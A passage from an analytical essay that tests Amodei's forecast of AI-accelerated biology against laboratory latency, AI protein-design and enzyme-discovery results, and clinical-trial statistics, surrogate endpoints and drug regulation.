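Jones and Tonetti's history of automation supports this reply. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then used an ox and a plough, and now use tractors guided by GPS. Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87% of American business productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks, so most growth came from fixing weak links. The figure is uncertain because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks businesses had automated, and their results change a lot if the true rate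 of automation was half as high.

They also acknowledge that substitution becomes easier when firms can change which tasks machines do. So a value of σ that fits today's research methods may be too low once AI has had several years to reorganize research. But the historical changes took decades, and Amodei's forecast allows 5 to 10 years.

Redesigning one step may also just make another the largest delay. Suppose the 12-year drug programme consists of two years of thinking and paperwork, three years in the laboratory and seven of human testing. If AI made the thinking and paperwork instant, the programme would be 1.2 times as fast. If regulators also accepted a one-year test in place of the seven-year one, it would be three times as fast, and laboratory work would become the largest delay. A tenfold gain would then require cutting the laboratory work from three years to about ten weeks.

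Someone also has to show that a shortcut gives the right answer. If this meant comparing a one-year test with a new seven-year trial, the test would not be ready until seven years into the decade, leaving time for three one-year cycles. If AI could validate the test in one year using records of past trials, there would be time for nine.

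## How far laboratory experiments can be shortened

In the example of the 12-year drug programme, a tenfold speed-up would leave about ten weeks for laboratory work. That is roughly how long it takes to breed one generation of mice. Whether research can go that fast depends on how many experiments AI can make unnecessary, and on how much of the waiting in the rest comes from natural processes rather than laboratory practices.

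### What takes the time

| Step | Typical time | What mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Division of a gut bacterium | 20 minutes in ideal conditions | Nature |
| Division of a human cell in a dish | About a day | Nature |
| Growth of brain tissue from stem cells | One to nine months, depending on how mature it has to be | Nature |
| One generation of mice | 9 to 11 weeks | Nature |
| Life of a laboratory mouse | 2 to 3 years | Nature |
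| Chemical reaction in drug-making | Minutes to days | Nature, though heat and catalysts help |
| Contract laboratory's report on one compound | About 4 days | Practice |
| Construction of a large particle accelerator | 14 years for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, from approval to first beam | Mostly practice |

Researchers can often shorten an experiment by reducing the number of biological steps it needs, although they can't speed up the steps themselves. Growing a million identical cells from one edited cell takes 20 doublings, or about 20 days. With an instrument sensitive enough to work with a thousand cells, researchers would need only ten doublings, or about ten days.

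Biologists who wanted a mouse with three altered genes used to alter each gene in a separate mouse and cross the descendants over several generations. With CRISPR, they can often alter all three in one embryo, which saves months. Researchers studying ageing can also choose an animal that ages faster, such as a roundworm that lives about three weeks, but worms are a much poorer guide to human ageing than mice are.

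Engineers have more freedom to save time when building a machine. Most of the collider's 14 years went on paying for, manufacturing and installing thousands of parts, and no law of nature requires that to take so long. The self-multiplying factories that Davidson and Hadshar imagine would speed this up a great deal.

Many shorter waits also result from how laboratories organise their work. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a routine job in which a contract laboratory checked a compound's identity and purity. The two instruments took about 13 minutes in total, but the finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. Claude analysed the raw files from both instruments in parallel, taking 23 minutes for one set and 19 for the other. It put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

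Claude was not faster than the chemists at everything. The laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on work for one of the two analyses. Most of the four days was spent waiting, partly because the laboratory ran a follow-up test three days after the first measurement. Claude proposed the same test as soon as it had read the first file. An AI that is always available can remove this kind of delay even if it works no faster than a person.

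Such waits add up over a long project. Fortune (2026) interviewed staff at Anthropic and at the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research centre in Seattle, who are using AI agents for analysis, data labelling and coordination, which can stretch research into years. AI can shorten this work directly because none of it has to wait for a cell or an animal to grow.

### Choosing better experiments

Predicting results lets researchers skip experiments that would fail. Protein design is a good test of this, because many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. A protein that does this is called a binder, and designing one from scratch has usually taken a specialist weeks or months.

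In a trial that Anthropic reported in August 2026, two Claude models designed small binders for 15 target proteins. Researchers gave them a long prompt, specialized protein-design software and one or two days, then left them to work alone. Two outside companies made and tested the 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound. The success rate ranged from 22.6% to 35.1%, depending on the model and set-up, compared with a typical 10–15%.

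Most of the targets were common benchmarks in protein design, so the models might do worse on an obscure protein. Results also varied greatly by target. None of the 90 designs for one large bacterial protein clearly bound to it. The generally weaker model produced binders for TNFα, which several important arthritis drugs block, while the stronger model failed. This is slight evidence for using several different models instead of a million copies of the best one.

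The trial made the design stage much shorter, but Anthropic says testing designs in a laboratory still takes weeks. Suppose design used to take four weeks and testing takes another four. Cutting design to two days would make the full cycle 1.9 times as fast. If design used to take 12 weeks instead, cutting it to two days would make the cycle 3.7 times as fast. In either case, making design instant would save only two more days.

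The better success rate mainly saves materials and money, rather than time. If each design has a 12% chance of working, a laboratory must test 24 to be 95% sure of finding a binder. At 35%, it needs only seven, but it can test 24 in the same time. Better predictions shorten the project only when they make a second round of testing unnecessary, as they would if the whole first batch had otherwise failed.

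Anthropic notes that small binders of this kind are not a standard type of drug and that tight binding is only the first step towards a medicine.

### Running many at once

OpenAI tried a different approach in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026. Its GPT-6 announcement describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code instead of using specialized biology software. For the laboratory test, however, specialized models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to make.

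OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 small binders against five targets, and 35 (10.9%) bound. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) notes that this is below the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model. OpenAI's models did better at revising existing proteins. Of 182 new sequences for the parts of small antibodies that grip a target, 128 bound.

The breakdown by target shows why it helps to run many tests at once. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for one target, 8, 5 and 3 for three others, and one for TrkA, a protein involved in pain. If OpenAI tested about 64 designs for each target, the success rate for TrkA was 1.6%. At that rate, a batch of ten would have had about a 15% chance of containing a success, and the researchers would probably have needed several more rounds.

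Testing in parallel therefore raises throughput and can shorten the search for something rare, but it does not shorten each test. According to oaoage, the designs still have to pass later tests of whether they bind only to the right protein, remain stable, have the intended effect and are safe. These tests depend on one another more than the binding tests do, since there is little point in checking the safety of a protein that has no effect.

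Anthropic's set of targets included four of OpenAI's five, and the fifth accounted for more than half of OpenAI's successes. This suggests that an AI with good specialized tools currently designs better binders than one that relies mostly on its own reasoning, though the testing companies may have defined binding differently.

The same approach works for basic biology. With CRISPR, researchers can switch off thousands of genes in one dish, a different gene in each group of cells, and see which cells change. The experiment takes about as long as it would for a single gene, but someone has to interpret thousands of results. Anthropic describes how the Cheeseman Lab, which runs such experiments, is using AI to automate the interpretation, removing a delay that running more experiments would otherwise create.

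### Earlier signs and simpler stand-ins

Researchers can also reduce latency itself by measuring an early sign of success instead of waiting for the final result, or by using cells or small pieces of tissue in place of animals.

Biologists can turn ordinary adult cells back into stem cells by adding a few natural proteins, a process called reprogramming. In a 2025 project by OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing, an AI model trained on protein data redesigned these proteins, and researchers tested the new versions on cells in a dish. The new proteins raised the levels of markers, molecules that a cell makes as it turns into a stem cell, more than 50-fold compared with the natural ones, according to oskarpearson in *OpenAI and Retro Biosciences Develop AI Model That Achieves 50x Improvement*. The treated cells also repaired DNA damage better.

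If a test of this sort takes two weeks, a laboratory could run more than 50 in a row during the two to three years that one mouse lifespan study takes. That cut in latency would be large enough to change Amodei's forecast if the quick test gave the same result as the lifespan study.

But a strong signal in a dish is weak evidence that a treatment would extend anyone's life. Cells that turn all the way back into stem cells inside an animal can form tumours, so a more powerful reprogramming protein might be more dangerous. OpenAI warns that computer tests of protein models, an earlier stage of the work, are often of limited value because better scores may not carry over to the real world. Similarly, results in a dish may not carry over to mice, and results in mice may not carry over to people.

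Tissue grown from human stem cells may resemble a patient's own tissue more closely than mouse tissue does, but it still lacks most of an organ's surroundings in the body, including a full immune system and the hormones that other organs release. Researchers can trust it for one purpose, such as testing whether a drug poisons liver cells, long before they can trust it to predict memory loss in old age.

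A stand-in for a slow result has to be checked against that result, as a shortened trial does. AI might do this check in months where researchers already have frozen samples and records from old studies.

### Robots in the laboratory

Investors have put a lot of money into autonomous laboratories. By October 2025, the start-up Lila Sciences had raised more than half a billion dollars to automate the scientific process, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (2025).

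Robots save time mainly between steps. If an experiment has ten consecutive steps that each need six hours in a machine, staff who start one step each working day would finish in about 12 days, counting the weekend. A robot that starts each step as soon as the last one ends would finish in two and a half days. But a robot would save almost no time on an experiment that consists of waiting 20 days for cells to divide.

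In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced a test in which GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory, using the results of each round to plan the next. The goal was to lower the cost of making proteins with the contents of broken-open cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 different mixtures, and the cost of producing a protein fell by 40%.

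That is an average of 6,000 experiments per round, far more than a human team would normally attempt, but the rounds still had to run one after another. The task was also unusually well suited to automation, with advantages that an experiment on mouse behaviour would lack: the reactions take hours, a machine can measure the result, and nothing has to grow.

McCarty argues that biologists must make experiments easier and faster to run before AI can do its best work, because the resulting data would help them build better models. Those models could in turn help improve experiments. Amodei's virtual biologist could improve laboratory methods as well as use them, but today's manufacturers would still have to build the first robots and instruments, at something like today's speed.

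### Research that needs no laboratory

Mathematics and software give some idea of how fast AI can work when it doesn't have to wait for cells to grow. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a proof by OpenAI's AI of the Unique Games Conjecture, open since 2002. The conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. In November, an AI proof followed for the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the pattern of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

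Software changed almost as quickly. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Experts had needed 20 person-years to verify one small operating-system core, though they proved much more about it than Claude did about a typical library.

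These successes make it hard to argue that slow institutions are always what makes science slow. Mathematicians also have journals, careers and crowded fields, yet some of their most famous problems were solved within weeks of one another. An AI that finds a proof can also complete the work without requesting funding or samples, which is rarely possible in biology.

AI's results in mathematics are weaker evidence about how fast it could advance medicine, because a proof is complete once a checker accepts it, while an equally brilliant idea about Alzheimer's would still have to be tested by experiment.

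### A possible gene-editing tool

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the closest AI has come to the kind of discovery that counts under Amodei's thesis. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Amodei called it a "Claude-led discovery" of a molecular machine that might turn out to be a new way to edit genes.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that AI agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for 21.5 hours without human input. Their one starting instruction was to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

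One agent found evenly spaced repeats while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report. The repeats are part of a three-part system from viruses that infect bacteria: the enzyme, a partner gene next to it, and 3 to 21 copies of a repeat about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

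The repeats resemble those in CRISPR. Constantin adds that only a few known systems share ART's combination of features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) points out that other important tools also began as oddities in nature. For example, the standard method of copying DNA uses a heat-resistant enzyme that biologists found in a bacterium from a Yellowstone hot spring.

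In experiments so far, Anthropic's scientists have found that the repeat array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In existing data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after it infected a cell, a large enough share that they are probably useful to the virus.

Nobody has yet shown that the enzyme is active, that it acts on those RNAs, or that ART edits anything. *总编辑圈点丨人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) lists what researchers still have to find out, including what the short RNAs target, what the partner protein does and how the system is controlled. If the answers are encouraging, researchers would need to make ART work in human cells, direct it to a chosen gene and check that it does not alter other genes.

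ART is therefore a promising lead, but it does not yet belong on a list with CRISPR. The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the work "genuinely intriguing", but Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results were preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing.

People may also have contributed more to the discovery than the announcement implied. Recul reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher in Copenhagen, says his unpublished doctoral work describes essentially the same finding. He had kept drafts and analyses on a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot prove that it did, but he suspects the search drew on more human knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

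*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, says transcripts of the session show that Claude spotted the system by examining its DNA directly. That could be true even if Mestre saw it first. It would then be another case of multiple discovery, and AI would have brought the finding forward by less than it seemed to. The search would still be impressively fast, since a specialist might need weeks or months to do the same analysis.

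ART's development could be a useful test of the thesis. About 26 years passed between the first observation of CRISPR's repeats and its use to edit human cells. A tenth of that would be 2.6 years, which for ART means spring 2029. Researchers should easily beat the old pace, because they already have huge databases and know what a gene-editing system looks like. If ART turns out to have no use in gene editing, it will provide little evidence about speed either way.

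### Why biology has moved more slowly

Experiments are only one possible reason AI has advanced faster in software than in biology. Laura Luebbert, who builds tools for tracking viral outbreaks, proposes two others in *Agents in biology*, a post on Anthropic's website. Biological databases are better suited to people clicking through web pages than to AI agents, and biology has few simple, meaningful tests of whether an answer is right.

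Luebbert's team tested the first explanation on a task that needs no experiment. They gave several AI systems 120 requests for virus sequences from a public database, covering 40 pathogens, and compared the results with manually checked counts. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. On one request that should have returned 266 Ebola sequences, Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, returned 106 on its first attempt, 15 on its second and five on its third.

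Although all the data were available, the AI could not reliably retrieve them, and such mistakes can ruin the research that follows. When the team used one of the incomplete sets to reconstruct an outbreak that began around January 2014, the analysis dated its origin to 1922.

The researchers then gave the same systems a tool that retrieves sequences the same way every time. Accuracy rose above 90% for all of them, and the best reached 99.7%. One piece of software, with no new experiments, therefore closed a large part of the gap on this task. Luebbert expects that models may soon manage without such tools, though she thinks reliable tools would still be cheaper and easier to check. Poor access to data looks like a problem that will last at most a year or two after powerful AI arrives.

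LatchBio's *Agentic biology is shaped like software* is more optimistic about checking. It argues that analyzing biological measurements gives an AI plenty of feedback, much as code does, so AI will become useful there before it becomes an autonomous scientist. LatchBio makes software for biologists, so it has an interest in this view. But Claude's work on the chemical samples fits it well, because Claude could compare its reading of a file with the instrument's recorded totals and correct itself within minutes.

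Checking whether a new idea about biology is true is slow because it requires an experiment. A model can get 1,440 rounds of feedback in a day from a software test that takes one minute, but only 17 in a year from a laboratory test that takes three weeks. Each laboratory round can include thousands of measurements, but there are far fewer chances to use the results of one attempt to improve the next. This affects training as well as research, since AI companies improve their models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems whose answers a computer can check.

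Anthropic says that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. Mathematics is the extreme case, but it has quick checks and also needs no experiments, so it cannot show which of these causes matters more.

AI models trained on about 40 years of weather records now often beat physics-based forecasts, even though nobody can run a controlled experiment on the atmosphere and a new ten-day forecast takes ten days to check. During training, the models make millions of forecasts of past weather, which can be checked against the records immediately. AlphaFold succeeded in a similar way, using protein structures that researchers had already determined.

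Slow experiments therefore delay AI most where no such archive of data exists. Data are scarce largely because nobody has had the time, money or tools to run the experiments that would produce them, so an AI that needs new data about the body has to wait for those experiments. An AI that only needs to make better use of old data can move almost as fast as it does in software.

Amodei's forecast is also more plausible for tools than for cures because experiments on tools take less time. Researchers can test a new gene-editing tool on cells within a week or two. Feng Zhang's team spent almost two years getting CRISPR to work in human cells, long enough for about 50 two-week experiments run one after another. An AI that chose its experiments well enough to need only five could have finished in ten weeks. The first experiment on a treatment meant to slow ageing in mice would still be running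 after ten weeks.

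## Clinical trials and drug regulation

Testing a new drug in people takes about as long as Amodei's entire compressed century. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, puts the median clinical development time at ten years in 2025. The median was 8.9 years in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), so AI had not yet made the process faster overall.

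### Where the time goes

The average times below cover 2011 to 2020 and come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The success rates cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | Average time | Share of drugs that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 55% |
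| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 92% |
| All stages | 10.5 years | 6.7% |

Only about one drug in 15 that enters human trials reaches the market.

In *Sources & Evidence*, the newsletter Deep Phenotype divides the time differently to work out how much of it AI could save. It starts from a typical nine years between choosing a drug candidate and launching it.

| Part of the process | Months | Months AI could save |
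|---|---|---|
| Biology: treating patients and waiting for outcomes | 54 | 0 |
| Operations: opening sites, recruiting patients, handling data | 26 | 10–16 |
| Regulatory review | 16 | 0 |
| Laboratory and animal work before human trials | 12 | 1–3 |
| Total | 108 | 12–19 |

At best, nine years would shrink to about seven and a half. The estimates are rough, and the figure for operations is what remained after subtracting the others.

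The estimate probably understates what AI could do. Most trials recruit patients gradually, so some are already taking the drug while doctors are still looking for others, and Deep Phenotype counts this overlap as time required by biology. Suppose a trial takes 18 months to recruit its patients and follows each of them for 12, so that it lasts 30 months in all. If AI found every patient in the first month, the trial would last 13 months, even though each patient would still be followed for 12.

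However, recruitment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024, Applied Clinical Trials reports. The gaps between trials also grew, by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Companies spend these gaps deciding whether to continue and preparing the next trial, which is mostly work that AI could speed up.

AI could also shorten regulatory review, since much of it is reading. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026). A 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. But making review instant would now save less than a year. Meanwhile, trials have become longer, averaging 89.8 months in 2014–2018 compared with 83.1 in 2008–2013.

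### Why stronger drugs need smaller trials

Amodei thinks much but by no means all of the slowness of trials comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it does more good than harm.

The statistics support him. Researchers describe a drug's effect on survival by its hazard ratio (HR), the death rate among treated patients divided by the rate among untreated ones. A drug that cuts the death rate by 20% has a hazard ratio of 0.8. The size of the trial depends on the number of deaths, or "events", because a trial in which nobody dies cannot show that a drug prevents deaths. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula for the number of events is:

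D = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)² ≈ 31.4 / (ln HR)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

The table applies the formula to an imaginary trial with 1,000 patients, half of whom get the drug. In this trial, all the patients join on the same day, the drug works at once, and 26% of untreated patients die within a year.

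| Cut in the death rate | Deaths needed | Length of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,830 | Impossible with 1,000 patients |
| 20% | 630 | 3.7 years |
| 30% | 247 | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 65 | Under 4 months |
| 80% | 12 | Under a month |

For a disease this deadly, a trial of a drug that halved the death rate could show a benefit in a tenth of the time needed for a typical weak drug. A one-year trial would be realistic.

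Choosing the right patients can shrink a trial just as improving the drug would. Suppose a drug halves the death rate in 40% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Across all patients, the death rate falls by 20%, and a trial needs 630 deaths to detect it. If AI could identify the 40% in advance, a trial of those patients would need only 65 deaths, although doctors would have to screen an average of two and a half people for each one they enrolled.

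In *AI After Drug Development*, Abhishaike Mahajan describes trying to do this at Noetik, a start-up that uses AI to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug. Mahajan says 95% of cancer drugs fail and would consider a 70% failure rate a success, since six times as many drugs would then work. But Mahajan admits it is "not obviously true" that AI of this kind has produced results so far.

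Stronger drugs would also help if AI discovers drugs so quickly that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up", as Amodei worried in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Trials might run short of patients too, but stronger drugs can be tested in smaller trials. Ten trials that need 65 deaths each use about as many patients as one that needs 630.

A drug's benefits can be obvious long before its rare harms are. If none of 300 patients has a particular side effect, doctors can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one person in 100. To be equally confident that it affects fewer than one in 1,000, they need 3,000 patients without it, however well the drug works.

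Merck tested its osteoporosis drug odanacatib on more than 16,000 women in a programme that lasted 12 years. The drug worked, but Merck abandoned it after an analysis found a higher risk of stroke, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. A trial just large enough to prove the benefit might have missed this risk.

Someone with pancreatic cancer might reasonably accept an unknown risk of one in 100, but a healthy person taking a pill to prevent Alzheimer's should not. One-year trials are therefore much more plausible for cures of deadly diseases than for prevention, which makes up a large part of Amodei's list.

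### Teslo's reply

Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* responds to a claim from the same interview that better drugs would let trials finish in a year. Teslo attributes the figure to Amodei, but in the transcript Patel says "suppose it takes a year", after Amodei has said only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". This barely affects the argument, because Amodei had suggested about a year himself in 2024.

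Teslo objects that the claim confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. The chance of success depends on the drug, while the speed depends on recruiting patients, satisfying regulators, shipping the drug to hospitals and waiting for results. Making a trial more likely to succeed therefore does not automatically make it faster.

Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, is her main example. Rats that have had their ovaries removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, so researchers can tell in advance which drugs are likely to work. As a result, 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet a typical phase 3 trial enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

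The example shows that trials can be slow even when the success rate is high. But Amodei's argument is about the size of a drug's effect, which is different from the success rate. A company can be almost certain that its drug works and still need a huge trial if the effect is small.

Even in Teslo's example, a much better drug would allow a much faster trial. Suppose 2% of untreated women have a fracture each year. By the sample-size formula, a trial of a drug that cut fractures by 20% would need about 11,700 women for three years, which is close to the size of real trials. A trial of a drug that halved fractures would need only about 1,450 women for three years, or 4,350 for one year.

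But the next drug would then be harder to test. Once an effective treatment exists, doctors can't ethically give high-risk patients a placebo for years, so a new drug has to beat the old one. If the old drug has already halved fractures and the new one halves them again, fractures are rarer and the trial needs twice as many women as the first did. Mary Bouxsein, a bone researcher at Harvard, warned in 2008 that partly effective drugs were making new ones harder to test for this reason. Successful early drugs from AI could likewise make its later ones harder to test.

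A higher success rate would still be very valuable, even if no trial ran any faster. If 90% of drugs passed each of the three phases, and regulators still approved 92% of those that passed all three, 67% of drugs entering trials would reach patients. That is ten times today's share, so if the same number of drugs entered trials, medicine would get ten times as many new ones. But companies would have to run about six times as many phase 3 trials, because more drugs would reach that phase, and the first of the new drugs would still take about a decade to arrive.

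Teslo's two variables are less separate than she suggests, because companies that are more confident in a drug can also save time directly by overlapping its trials. Suppose a company could start a $500 million phase 3 trial without waiting for the phase 2 results. At today's 28% success rate in phase 2, it would waste an average of $360 million, so it waits. At 90%, the average waste would be $50 million, which might be a good price for getting to market years earlier.

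Her argument about which diseases would benefit is better supported. A 2015 study she cites found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours, and attributed the difference to blood cancer's shorter trials. Bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raised investment by an estimated 7% to 23%. If AI makes drugs better but leaves trials slow, companies will probably concentrate on diseases where trials give quick results and neglect the others.

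### Does her argument assume today's science?

A reader commenting on the essay at Asimov Press objected that Teslo was thinking of narrow AI systems that design molecules, not the powerful AI that Amodei has in mind. Such an AI might invent accurate simulations of the body or grow organs to test drugs on. It could then try thousands of versions of a treatment before giving one to a patient. If every patient in the trial were perfectly healthy a few months later, the reader added, nobody would insist on a 15-year study.

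Another reader replied that John von Neumann, one of the smartest people of the 20th century, was no better at discovering drugs than a mediocre pharmaceutical scientist today. The first reader answered that von Neumann helped invent the computer, which has helped scientists discover many drugs.

This is a good objection to Teslo's claim that AI can't approach certainty without much more data from human trials. Nobody knows how much a superintelligence could learn from existing data. But regulators would need evidence before they trusted its predictions. To be 95% confident that a simulator is wrong less than 1% of the time, they would have to see it make about 300 correct predictions in a row. Old trials would be a poor test, since their results may be in the AI's training data. Testing it on new trials would take as long as those trials do.

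A miracle drug is a more convincing example, because doctors could see patients recover without having to trust the AI. But this applies only to drugs for people who are already ill. When someone takes a preventive drug and stays healthy, doctors can't tell whether that person would have stayed healthy without it.

### What Covid made possible

Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines for Covid as an example of a fast trial. He says they were approved in nine months and arguably should have been approved in about two. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their vaccine to the first volunteers on 23 April 2020 and began their large trial on 27 July. In November they reported 170 cases of Covid among about 43,000 participants, 162 of them in the placebo group. Britain authorized the vaccine on 2 December, just over seven months after the first injection.

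The companies saved most of the time by overlapping steps. They prepared the large trial while still comparing versions of the vaccine in small groups, and regulators read the data as they arrived. Factories also made millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Governments reduced the financial risk of this by ordering in advance. In July, for example, the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine succeeded.

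Regulators still required a placebo-controlled trial, but they did not wait for long follow-up before authorizing emergency use. The FDA asked for about two months of safety data after the second dose, and it did not grant full approval until August 2021. Completing the whole process in two months would have required a much larger change, because the large trial had not begun two months after the first injection.

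The vaccine trial fits Amodei's theory well, because the vaccine prevented 95% of cases and the disease was widespread. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for hospitalized Covid patients, fits it much less well. Its organizers enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after drafting the plan. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives, and the National Health Service began using it the same day.

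In the final figures, 22.9% of patients given dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those given only the usual care. The benefit was larger for patients on ventilators, whose death rate fell by about a third. Detecting such a modest overall effect required data from 6,425 patients, almost 1,600 of whom died, but the answer came in three months.

RECOVERY was fast because patients were plentiful and the outcome could be measured after only four weeks. Its organizers also made it easy to take part. Ordinary doctors and nurses in 176 hospitals enrolled patients through a website and filled in short forms. The organizers didn't have to manufacture a placebo, and they didn't need a phase 1 trial because doctors had used the drug for decades.

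Weak drugs therefore slow trials mainly when patients are hard to recruit or outcomes take a long time to appear. Better organization can make recruitment much faster, even without better drugs. But a pandemic is an unusually favourable case, because hospitals can't give every disease the priority they gave Covid, and for most diseases 28 days is too short to tell whether a treatment has worked.

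### Surrogate endpoints

When the outcome that matters takes a long time to appear, researchers can sometimes measure a surrogate endpoint, which regulators accept in its place. For example, a trial might measure patients' bone density instead of counting their fractures. Drugs that receive accelerated approval, which often relies on a surrogate, finish clinical development about three years sooner, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

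Proving that a surrogate works can take a long time. Doctors have measured bone density routinely since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial records it. In 2013, Bouxsein and other academics set out to show that it could replace fractures as the outcome trials measure. By the time they finished, they had data on 160,000 patients from 52 trials run by about 15 companies, according to ASBMR, the American bone research society.

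The group needed no new experiments, but it spent five years finding the data and getting permission to use them. Some datasets had changed owners several times through mergers. The group had about $2 million in total, less than half a per cent of the cost of one large fracture trial, and its members did the work alongside their teaching and research. The Institute for Progress explains that companies had little reason to pay, because their competitors could use the surrogate too.

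The group made its first formal submission to the FDA in 2018. The agency promised a final decision by January 2025 and gave it on 19 December, 12 years after the project began.

None of those 12 years was spent waiting for biological processes. AI could have found, cleaned and analysed the data much faster, but it could not have made the companies share them or the regulator decide. The government might have saved more time by requiring companies to share trial data and giving the FDA a deadline than a superintelligence could have saved under the old rules.

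The new surrogate will also save less time than its supporters hoped. The Institute for Progress, in *Proxy Praxis* (2025), says each extra year of a trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It expected bone density trials to need only 500 to 1,000 patients and less than 18 months. But in December 2025 the FDA accepted the change in hip bone density after 24 months as the measure. Including recruitment, a trial will probably still last about three years, though it will be far smaller and cheaper.

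The FDA had reason to be careful. In an earlier trial, fluoride made patients' bones denser but did not reduce fractures, because the new bone was more brittle. Bone density is a safer surrogate for fractures now, since nearly all modern osteoporosis drugs work through the cells that build and remove bone, whereas fluoride changed the bone's chemistry directly. But an old surrogate might still fail for a completely new kind of drug, and AI may well produce many of these.

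Teslo accepts this risk. She told a reader who worried about bad surrogates that she would be happy for some drugs to be "not super efficacious" if patients got more good drugs overall. This judgement depends on values as well as science, so greater intelligence alone could not settle it.

### Ageing

Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case, because proving that a treatment extends healthy life would mean following many people for decades. Amodei also singles out ageing as a field that needs a faster way to learn from each attempt.

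How long a trial would take depends on what the treatment does. Suppose a drug halves the speed at which people age, and 10,000 people aged 70 join a trial, half of them taking the drug. About 2% of 70-year-olds die each year, and the death rate doubles roughly every eight years of age. After one year, the treated group would be biologically only six months younger than the untreated group, and its death rate would be 4% lower. After eight years, it would be 29% lower.

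On these assumptions, the trial would need about six and a half years to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Even with 100,000 people, it would need about three years. The drug would be one of the greatest discoveries in history, but its effect would be tiny at first, so Amodei's argument about drugs that work well would mostly not apply.

A treatment that reversed ageing would be far easier to test. If it gave 70-year-olds the death rate of people aged 54, about 1,300 volunteers would be enough to show the benefit in a year.

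Treatments that people have to start young are the hardest to test. Under the same assumptions, a trial of the ageing drug in 10,000 people aged 46 would take about 11 years, because so few would die. That is shorter than Teslo's decades but longer than Amodei's whole window. A surrogate, such as a blood test for biological age, could shorten the trial. However, bone researchers validated their surrogate with 52 earlier trials, many of drugs that worked. Ageing researchers have no such collection, so they would have to run at least a few of the long trials first.

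### Changing the rules

Some delays exist only because of how countries regulate trials. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them. The sponsor notifies the regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial but does not repeat the committee's scientific review. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA normally review a phase 1 trial before it starts.

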